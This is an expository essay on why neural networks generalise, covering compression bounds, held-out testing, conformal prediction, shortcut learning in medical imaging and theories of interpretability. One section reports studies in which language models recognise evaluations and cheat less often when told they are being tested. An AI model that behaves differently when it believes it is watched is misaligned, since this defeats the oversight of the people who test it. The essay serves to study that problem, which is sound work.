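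These bounds can give useful numbers for real networks. Wilson cites Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who showed in 2022, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures. He adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than small ones do, though he considers the reason an open question. The bounds also distinguish learning from memorising. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits with their true labels, but vacuous ones when the labels were noisy.

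The method usually requires a model trained to be compressible. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to certify an ordinary network. They trained a second, simpler model with a good bound of its own and measured how often the two disagreed on unlabelled pictures. The original network can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or where the two disagree, so adding the two rates gives a bound. Their CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 5.8 per cent, and the bound was 35 per cent with a compressed model as the substitute and 28 per cent with a PAC-Bayes one. A third substitute gave 17 per cent, but its own guarantee came from held-out data. An older bound based on the norms of the network's weights was about 4 × 10²¹ per cent.

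Bounds of 28 or 35 per cent show that the network has learned something, since guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, but they are far from explaining an error of 5.8 per cent. Wilson's bound is much worse at explaining perfect fits to noisy labels than perfect fits to clean ones. If a random tenth of a million yes-or-no labels are wrong, recording which ones takes about 469,000 bits, and a model that fits all the labels has to contain that information. The square root in the bound is then at least 0.40, so the bound could never show that the model's true risk was below 40 per cent. The true risk could still be close to 10 per cent, as with the trader's rule and its list of exceptions. More data would not help, because the list of exceptions grows with the data.

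### Where the assumption enters

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that it shows why simple models generalise. The compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, which depends on the data. No short model fits random labels, but some fairly short ones fit photographs of cats and trucks, and the bound does not explain why. Lotfi and colleagues attributed this to the large amount of structure in real datasets, which is a claim about the world and not part of the theorem.

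The choice of programming language raises a related problem, because the bound would hold just as well in a language with a very short name for "grue" and a long one for "green". The proof relies on the fact that few rules have short descriptions, since at most 2ᴷ rules can have a description of exactly *K* bits. Those rules need not be simple in any everyday sense, or more likely to be true. As with the classes discussed earlier, the guarantee comes from how few of them there are.

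Wilson and his critics are partly answering different questions. Someone with a trained model, a compressed file and a measured training error can apply the bound without assuming that the world is simple, as long as the examples come independently from one fixed source and the prior was chosen without looking at them. Wilson is right that the old theory is enough for that purpose. Explaining why networks trained on photographs turn out to be both accurate and compressible requires knowing something about both networks and photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to using the name "Occam's razor" as if it supplied that knowledge.

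The claim about networks has good experimental support. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of networks to a bias towards simple functions combined with structured data. Their main experiment, which they described in a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, used inputs made of seven yes-or-no values. There are only 128 such inputs, so they could examine whole functions. They trained networks on 64 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test inputs.

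The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the random starting weights from a wider range, which makes networks with one type of neuron less inclined towards simple functions. When the function to be learned was simple, these networks generalised much worse than networks with ordinary starting weights, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Both did badly when the function was complex. The weakened networks still had a strong bias, producing the simplest functions before training about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity, and the remaining bias was too weak to offset that growth. Changing the bias while keeping the data the same gives better evidence that the bias helps networks generalise than observing that successful networks tend to be simple. However, the experiment used a very small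 problem, and it shows that the bias helps only when the function to be learned is simple.

### Is the world simple, or only some of the data?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the assumption that simple models will do well, but endorse none of them. The boldest is to claim that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that an unexplained simplicity would not be a good explanation of that success. Chen's principle is also too general for the trader to work out from it which simple rules suit fruit.

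*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence against a universal preference for simplicity. The researchers studied the simple function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, which earlier work had linked to the bias towards simple models. They used an algorithm to search for a replacement, judging each candidate by how well networks using it predicted examples outside their training data. For image classification, the search produced almost no improvement, and when it started from the usual function, it ended with one very similar to another already in wide use.

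The result changed when the researchers kept the same images but had the network output the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, instead of choosing among ten categories. The best new functions were now irregular, and the resulting models were more complex and more accurate. The researchers found a similar pattern in 16 tabular datasets, on which ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Replacing the function closed the gap. They suggest that in a table a small change, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

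Another defence is that the simplicity comes from how people prepare data. Researchers choose categories, discard unclear cases and standardise measurements, so the resulting dataset may contain simple patterns that the world in general lacks. CIFAR-10, for example, has separate classes for cats and dogs and few pictures that could be either. This preparation probably explains part of the models' success on curated datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is less convincing for language models, because much of the training text comes from the internet with little preparation.

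That leaves assumptions about particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, offer one for images. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects, where it changes sharply. This mixture of smooth areas and edges appears at every scale, so the statistics of an image look much the same at different resolutions. Functions with a small norm also change gently, and several joined together approximate such a mixture well. If training favours functions with a small norm, it therefore favours functions that suit photographs. This is the step missing from the double-descent argument, at least for images. Batterman and Woodward also expect current networks to do worse on data without this structure, which fits what Teney and colleagues found with tabular data.

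This local defence has the best evidence of the three, and it resembles Norton's view that inductive inferences draw their strength from facts about a subject, not from universal rules. But it is less general than the classical guarantee of a small gap, which holds for every source of data. An argument based on the smoothness of photographs doesn't work for medical records or fruit, which each need a different one. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the local defence a retreat for this reason.

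Even where a preference for simplicity lowers the true risk, it can favour a rule that fails on cases from elsewhere. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a simple solution to a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades probably relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not in the cases that matter. The colour-only rule relies on such a shortcut, and would fail the trader in the orchard where ripe fruit stays green. It is very simple, so a network biased towards simple functions might well learn it.

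Knowing why networks generalise would not necessarily make any particular network interpretable. Batterman and Woodward think networks classify images by detecting statistical relations among many points at once, and they accept that these relations may not correspond to anything people can recognise. If so, a researcher could explain why image networks in general predict well and still be unable to say why one of them called a particular picture a cat.

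### Guarantees for language models

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies compression bounds to large language models. It studies a common training method in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The researchers used this method to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. They then trained a second copy, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher, through a much smaller set of adjustments, each rounded to one of five values. Only the adjustments count towards the compressed size used in the bound, because the original model was already fixed. On average, the student's adjustments were 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's.

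The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. At 95 per cent confidence, the student's guaranteed minimum accuracy on new problems was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, depending on the subject, and only 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. This is strong evidence that the student learned something in training that it could use on new problems, and not just the answers to old ones.

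The guarantee does not cover the teacher, which was more accurate than the student but far too large to certify this way. It applies only to average accuracy on problems from the same source as the training problems, so a company whose customers ask other kinds of questions cannot rely on it. It also covers only whether the final answer passes the check, not the reasoning, which can be faulty even when the answer is correct.

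In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certified models that label other language models' responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges, with up to 8 billion weights each, to four collections of labelled examples. In the most compact version of one 8-billion-weight judge, the adjustments took 64 bits, but the scale factors needed to decode them took another 512. Using one scale factor throughout reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. For the smallest collection, which had 792 examples, the file-size formula above gives a penalty of about 50 points at 576 bits and 19 at 80, though Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula.

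LoRA, a standard method of adaptation, produced much longer descriptions and a vacuous bound in every case. On the largest collection, with about 300,000 examples, the compact judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the standard ones, but their certified error rates were between 17 and 23 per cent instead of 100. The standard judges were therefore more accurate despite their vacuous bounds. Such a bound shows only that the method could not certify a model, which may still generalise well.

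The certificates hold only while the monitored model, its settings, its standing instructions and the mix of users' requests stay the same. An attacker who invents a new kind of request changes that mix. The certificates also measure agreement with the labels people supplied, so a judge that has learned a labeller's mistakes can still pass. The original judge must have been built without the certification examples, because the bound does not account for anything it had already memorised. Lamb and colleagues note that held-out examples can certify a judge of any size without compressing it, but this requires setting aside labelled data, which is often scarce in safety work.

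## How much do good test results prove?

Bounds computed from training data are usually too loose to explain how well a network predicts. A large enough set of held-out cases gives a much tighter guarantee, though only for new cases from the same source.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose the trader fixes her model and then tests it on *n* fresh fruits. The proof of the file-size bound started from an inequality for a single rule chosen in advance, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies here too, because she chose her model before seeing the test fruits. With 95 per cent confidence,

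true risk ≤ test error + √(ln 20 / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 fruits the square root is about 0.012, so the true risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. With her 20 fruits the square root is 0.27, so after 2 mistakes she can conclude only that the true risk is at most 37 per cent. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation lowers that bound to 28 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the size of the model, so it is the same for her two thresholds as for a network with billions of weights. But Lamb and colleagues note that a bound based only on the held-out error and the number of cases gives little insight into why a model generalises.

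The formula assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose the model. If the trader tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 fruits and keeps the best, she has to add ln 1,000 to ln 20, and the margin grows to 2.2 points. Developers have used some public test sets for years, adjusting new models based on earlier scores, and nobody can count how many models they have effectively tried.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues examined how much tuning models to existing test sets had inflated their scores. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, which one would not expect if developers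 had merely tuned their models to the old tests. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to slightly harder pictures. So even a careful attempt to resample from the same source produced a distribution shift, and its effect on ImageNet was about ten times the sampling margin for 10,000 cases.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more test cases. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. So 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.1 per cent. That rate would mean about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

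Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died in road accidents for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the engineers changed the software during those years, the earlier miles would count as evidence for the new model only if they could show that the change didn't matter.

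A low average error can also hide a group of cases on which the model always fails. If one variety makes up 1 per cent of the fruit and the model gets every fruit of that variety wrong, the true risk rises by only 1 percentage point. The trader can test that variety separately, but 10,000 fruits include only about 100 of that variety, and the margin for 100 fruits is 12 percentage points.

### A margin for each prediction

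A test error describes average performance, but a trader with a single fruit wants to know how far off the prediction for that fruit might be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, attaches a range to each prediction. Suppose the trader's model predicts how many days a fruit needs to ripen, and she wants ranges that contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

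1. She trains the model on some of her fruit and sets 99 others aside for calibration.
2. For each of the 99, she records a score, here the number of days between the prediction and the day the fruit ripened.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.5 days.
4. When the model predicts 6 days for a new fruit, she reports a range of 4.5 to 7.5 days.

If the new fruit comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. The score falls within the range if it is among the lowest 90, which has a 90 per cent chance of happening. With *n* calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − *α*, she would use the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cutoff.

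This works for any model, because a bad one just produces wide ranges. For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels instead of a range of days. If that set contains both "ripe" and "unripe", the trader can see that the prediction gives her no information about the fruit.

The 90 per cent is an average over many calibration samples and many fruits. With any one sample of 99, coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 points. Coverage can also be uneven across the fruit. Ranges that contain the answer every time for four-fifths of the fruit, and half the time for the rest, still average 90 per cent. If the trader changes orchards, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so the proof no longer applies.

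### Trusting a model on its record

Some philosophers think a good record is reason enough to trust a model. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek defended this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and called it computational reliabilism. It draws on the externalist idea that a reliable method can justify a belief even if nobody can explain the method. Doboszewski and Elder quote a later version by Durán and Karin Jongsma, on which researchers may believe an AI system's results because its algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. They compare this with scientific instruments such as microscopes, which people can learn to trust without understanding how they work. Durán and Formanek asked for more evidence than a test score, including checks on the code and the mathematics, stability when assumptions change, the history of earlier successes and failures,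 and expert judgement.

Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They relied on evidence that patients who took the drugs did better. A convincing mechanism can also mislead doctors. Because two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, doctors expected them to save survivors of heart attacks, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that patients taking them died more often. London argues that insisting on explanations may make medical decisions less accurate, and recommends using each model only for the tasks on which it has been validated.

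Most models have weaker evidence behind them than drugs tested in trials. A drug trial assigns patients at random and measures whether they recover, while a typical model test only checks whether the outputs match recorded labels. Hospitals could close that gap by running randomised trials of the model itself, but the results may still carry over to new settings less reliably than a drug's. A pill has the same ingredients everywhere and acts on broadly similar bodies, whereas a model's output can depend on anything in the file it receives, including traces of the scanner that made the image.

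Even when trials are good, applying their results elsewhere needs justification. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis that combined seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans in developing countries), each from a different country. Randomisation protected each local estimate from bias, but anyone who uses the result to decide on loans somewhere else has to trust that the seven countries cover the differences that matter and that past findings still apply. Someone also had to decide what to measure, for instance whether a goat in rural Mexico counts as consumption or as an investment. A model can predict such labels perfectly and still be useless for its intended purpose.

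Computational reliabilists can accept all this, since they claim reliability only over a specified range of conditions, but that range is hard to specify. If the trader's network is right about 95 per cent of the fruit from one orchard and 60 per cent from another, neither figure is obviously the right one for a third. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that nobody has a clear way to judge when test evidence is sufficient and diverse enough to trust a given model. They point to changes to images that are too small for people to see but drastically alter a model's output, and to "Clever Hans" predictions, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

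The reference answers in a test may be doubtful. Nobody can compare a picture of a black hole with the black hole itself, and astronomers rely heavily on simulations to model such objects. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque too. A model trained on those simulations could match them exactly and share all their faults. They think the problem lies in the simulations and would remain even if everyone understood the model.

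These objections do not refute computational reliabilism, but they show that the case for trusting a model depends mostly on the claim that the test cases resemble the cases in use, rather than on the test score itself. Researchers have often found that claim false.

### Models that tie on the test

Colour and softness rose together in the trader's first orchard, so she cannot use fruit from there to tell which of the two her model should rely on. Testing another 10,000 fruits from that orchard would give her more precise estimates of the test errors of a colour rule and a softness rule, but she still could not tell the two rules apart. This problem is called underspecification, and it occurs when training and test data are not enough to choose between models that behave differently elsewhere.

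Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed how common it is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. All the copies were right on about 76 per cent of the ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the researchers made the pictures coarse and blocky, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A buyer could not have used the ordinary test scores to predict which copy would do best on the altered pictures.

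They found the same pattern in models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Copies of a model that performed equally well on photographs from familiar cameras performed differently on those from a type of camera missing from the training data.

The differences can be much larger. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

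Some researchers treat such ties as a reason to choose a readable model from the equally accurate ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are tests on deliberately altered or unusual cases. These can break a tie, as the blocky pictures did, but only if somebody has thought of the relevant change in advance. For example, a team that had never heard of fruit that stays green when ripe would not test for it.

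### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

When the training data contain a shortcut, every copy of a model may learn it, and comparing copies will not reveal the problem. John Zech and colleagues studied such a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They trained each network on X-rays from one or two of these institutions, then tested it on X-rays from the institutions that supplied its training data and from others.

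The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on pictures from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out pictures from those two places but 0.815 on pictures from Indiana.

The likely reason is that 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture would have scored 0.861. Networks also learned to tell where a picture came from, and were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Hospitals differ in how they process images and in the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

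That shows the information was available, but it doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore varied how much more common pneumonia was at one hospital than at the other. When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks relied on it more and did worse on images from other hospitals. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which might have come from differences between the patients.

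During the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt networks of this kind for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same collections but below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. By altering images and mapping which areas influenced the output, they traced part of the success to text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

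A held-out test on a million of those pictures would have correctly shown excellent performance. The networks had a low true risk on the mixture of collections the pictures came from, but no clinic's patients come from that mixture.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Large general models learn from far more varied data, which should make any one hospital's markers less useful, but they have other shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks that combine text and images, then repeated the questions without the images. On a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from about 81 to about 68 per cent. Some of these correct answers were legitimate, because a written case history can be enough for a diagnosis. But several models also did better than chance on questions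 that needed the picture, so a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), by Chantal Shaib and colleagues, describes a grammatical shortcut. Some sentence patterns are so common in questions on certain subjects that a model can learn to associate the pattern with the answer. Models that correctly answered "Where is Paris located?" also replied "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar structure. A test that uses only normally worded questions gives the same score whether the model relies on the words or on the pattern.

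Users can also cause a distribution shift. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave three language models released in 2024 the full text of ten medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through the same scenarios, some with help from one of the models. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than those who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Participants left out symptoms or misread the models' replies. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on complete case descriptions would not show that they do.

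### When a model can recognise the test

A fruit classifier receives the same two numbers whether the trader is testing it or using it. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, also receives instructions, files and the results of its own actions. If test tasks look artificial, the agent's behaviour can depend on that feature of the input, just as the pneumonia networks' output depended on the hospital. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never in tasks with an obviously artificial file name. It would pass 3,000 tests with such file names, and the zero-failure calculation would put its failure rate at no more than 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would lower this estimate further and increase the error.

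This became a practical problem in 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports tests it ran on models before their release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every run of one of these tests whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without distorting the results, as long as this doesn't change what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term evaluation invariance for consistent behaviour whether or not a model believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's own audit, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal state concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts,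 compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell whether the other test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

A model may cheat less on a test when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and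 the comparison covers one task. If the result holds more widely, testers who announce the test will underestimate how often the newer model cheats.

A larger comparison found a bias in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six behaved well more often in real use than in comparable situations in OpenAI's safety evaluations. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the purpose of the evaluation changed the success rate substantially, and a correct description moved it in the opposite direction from a false one. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

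These results do not contradict each other. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned a test and named what was being tested, the agent's behaviour. Together, the results suggest that subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct for recognition, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and on what it treats as the test's subject.

Evidence from real use avoids the problem because the cases come from the right source. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. But cases from real use arrive without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards which outputs were failures, and by then a customer may already have acted on them.

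## What counts as understanding a model?

Test results cover only the kinds of cases that somebody has tested. Many researchers hope to learn more by understanding the model itself, but they disagree about what that takes. Some want to work through its calculations, some want to know what causes its predictions, and others want to forecast what it will do with new inputs. A person can meet one of these standards and fail another, even with a very small network.

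### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose the trader has trained the nine-number network, with its two middle neurons and one output neuron. Colour runs from 0 for green to 10 for deep red. One middle neuron, the "sum neuron", adds colour and softness, then subtracts 10. The other, the "redness neuron", subtracts 8 from the colour and ignores softness. Both replace negative results with zero. The output neuron takes the sum neuron's value, subtracts three times the redness neuron's value, and subtracts 1. If the total is above zero, the network classifies the fruit as ripe.

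| Colour | Softness | Sum neuron | Redness neuron | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | ripe |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | ripe |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | unripe |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −2 | unripe |

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. The trader's network easily meets this standard. No type of model is inherently readable by it, since a linear formula with thousands of features can be harder to follow than a compact network. Decision trees are harder to judge, because even a very large tree may use few of its questions for each prediction. Søgaard's million-question tree, if balanced, uses only about 20 for any one fruit, so a person could easily follow each prediction.

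Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following one path from input to output does not make the whole model transparent. The trader could work through dozens of fruits like the one in the top row, where the redness neuron contributes nothing, and never notice that extra redness can turn "ripe" into "unripe", as it does between colour 8 and colour 9 at softness 4. Creel thinks the trader needs to know how the parts work together, and that many worked examples are a poor substitute for this knowledge.

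Lipton also describes a standard called decomposability, which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The redness neuron meets it, because its value is how far the colour exceeds 8. But intuitive meanings can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or a weak immune system.

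### Purpose, connections and causes

The trader's assistant knows only that the network sorts ripe fruit from unripe and usually accepts fruit that is red and soft. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, calls this functional understanding, a term from work by Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld. In their example, someone can know that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her, without knowing that a circuit has connected the buzzer to the power. Páez thinks functional understanding is too little to justify trust, because patterns in past data may not last. If a supplier delivers fruit of colour 9 and softness 4, the assistant will wrongly expect the network to accept it.

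Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of something depend on one another. A person who understands the fruit network in this way knows that colour counts in a fruit's favour up to 8, and that each point beyond 8 lowers the total by 2. She can also work out the boundary. Up to colour 8, the network accepts a fruit if its colour and softness add up to more than 11. At colour 9 the softness must exceed 5, and at colour 10 it must exceed 7.

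Explanatory understanding concerns why something happened, such as why the network rejected a particular fruit. It rejected the fruit of colour 9 and softness 4 because the colour was above 8, which took 3 points off the total. Páez distinguishes understanding why from merely knowing why. Someone who hears on television that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming, but may not know how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. Likewise, a grower who hears that his fruit was "too red" can't tell whether a softer fruit of that colour would have passed, although at softness 6 it would. Páez concludes that understanding a decision requires some objectual understanding of the model that made it, and that trying out different inputs does not provide this.

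That seems too strict for the fruit network. With whole-number scores, colour and softness have only 121 combinations, and a grower who tried them all could answer almost any question about the network's predictions without knowing that it contains neurons. Páez's point is much stronger for a network whose inputs are photographs, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

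The grower with 121 results can forecast the network's behaviour but cannot say what produces it. *Gears vs Behavior* explains why this might matter with an example of two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that turn a wheel in exactly the same way, so no amount of data on the crank and the wheel would tell them apart. Someone who has seen the gears has an advantage when a motor turns the crank faster than any hand could, or when somebody throws a switch that nobody has tried. The essay grants that with plenty of data and no such changes, a forecaster can do very well without looking inside. In a season without deep red fruit, someone who had only watched the fruit network might forecast that it accepts whenever colour and softness add up to more than 11. He would be right until the first deep red delivery. Experiments are needed to find out how well anyone can forecast the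 behaviour of large networks.

### Levels of description

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed describing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what the system is for and why its strategy suits that goal. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks, where access to the weights gives researchers the implementation but not the algorithm.

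Knowing the goal is not enough to work out the algorithm either. The trader's network could have a twin with different weights. The twin's "base neuron" computes softness − 2 × colour + 20. Its "greenness neuron" computes 24 − 3 × colour, or zero if that is negative. The output neuron subtracts the greenness neuron's value and then 7 from the base neuron's value. For a fruit of colour 6 and softness 7, the total is 15 − 6 − 7 = 2, the same as the original's, and the two networks make the same prediction for every fruit with scores from 0 to 10. Yet the original has a neuron that lowers the output for colours above 8, while the twin has one that lowers it for colours below 8. The trader could also run either network on a phone or work it out on paper, so someone who knew the steps would still not know what machinery carried them out.

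Creel similarly divides the transparency of scientific software into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program follows. It differs from Páez's functional understanding, which concerns a program's purpose. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data.

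Scientists can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but found errors in the code only when they compared the results of two standard software packages. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays strike the electronics and corrupt the stored data, a problem nobody could find by reading the code. Creel thinks functional transparency is the kind people usually lack with neural networks.

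The trader could have the opposite problem. Suppose she understands her network perfectly, but under a warm lamp her scanner scores a fruit of colour 8 as 10. If the fruit has softness 5, the network rejects it because of the wrong colour score, and she will not find that error in the weights.

### Can a false account give understanding?

Post-hoc methods explain a large network with something simpler, such as the linear formula that LIME fits near a single case. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) describes what he calls the rationalisation objection to such methods. According to this objection, the formula probably provides little understanding because it computes something different from the model and sometimes disagrees with it. Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that the formula differs from the model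 and is imperfect, but denies that this prevents understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are strictly false.

One of his examples is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, where *R* is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both and is more accurate, but students who learn the simpler law still gain some understanding of gases. Another example is food sharing among vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for bats that have failed to feed. Biologists use a model to explain how this could have evolved. In the model, pairs of bats repeatedly exchange food, and they belong to an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove the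 effects of chance and genetic mixing, which makes the long-term benefit of returning favours visible.

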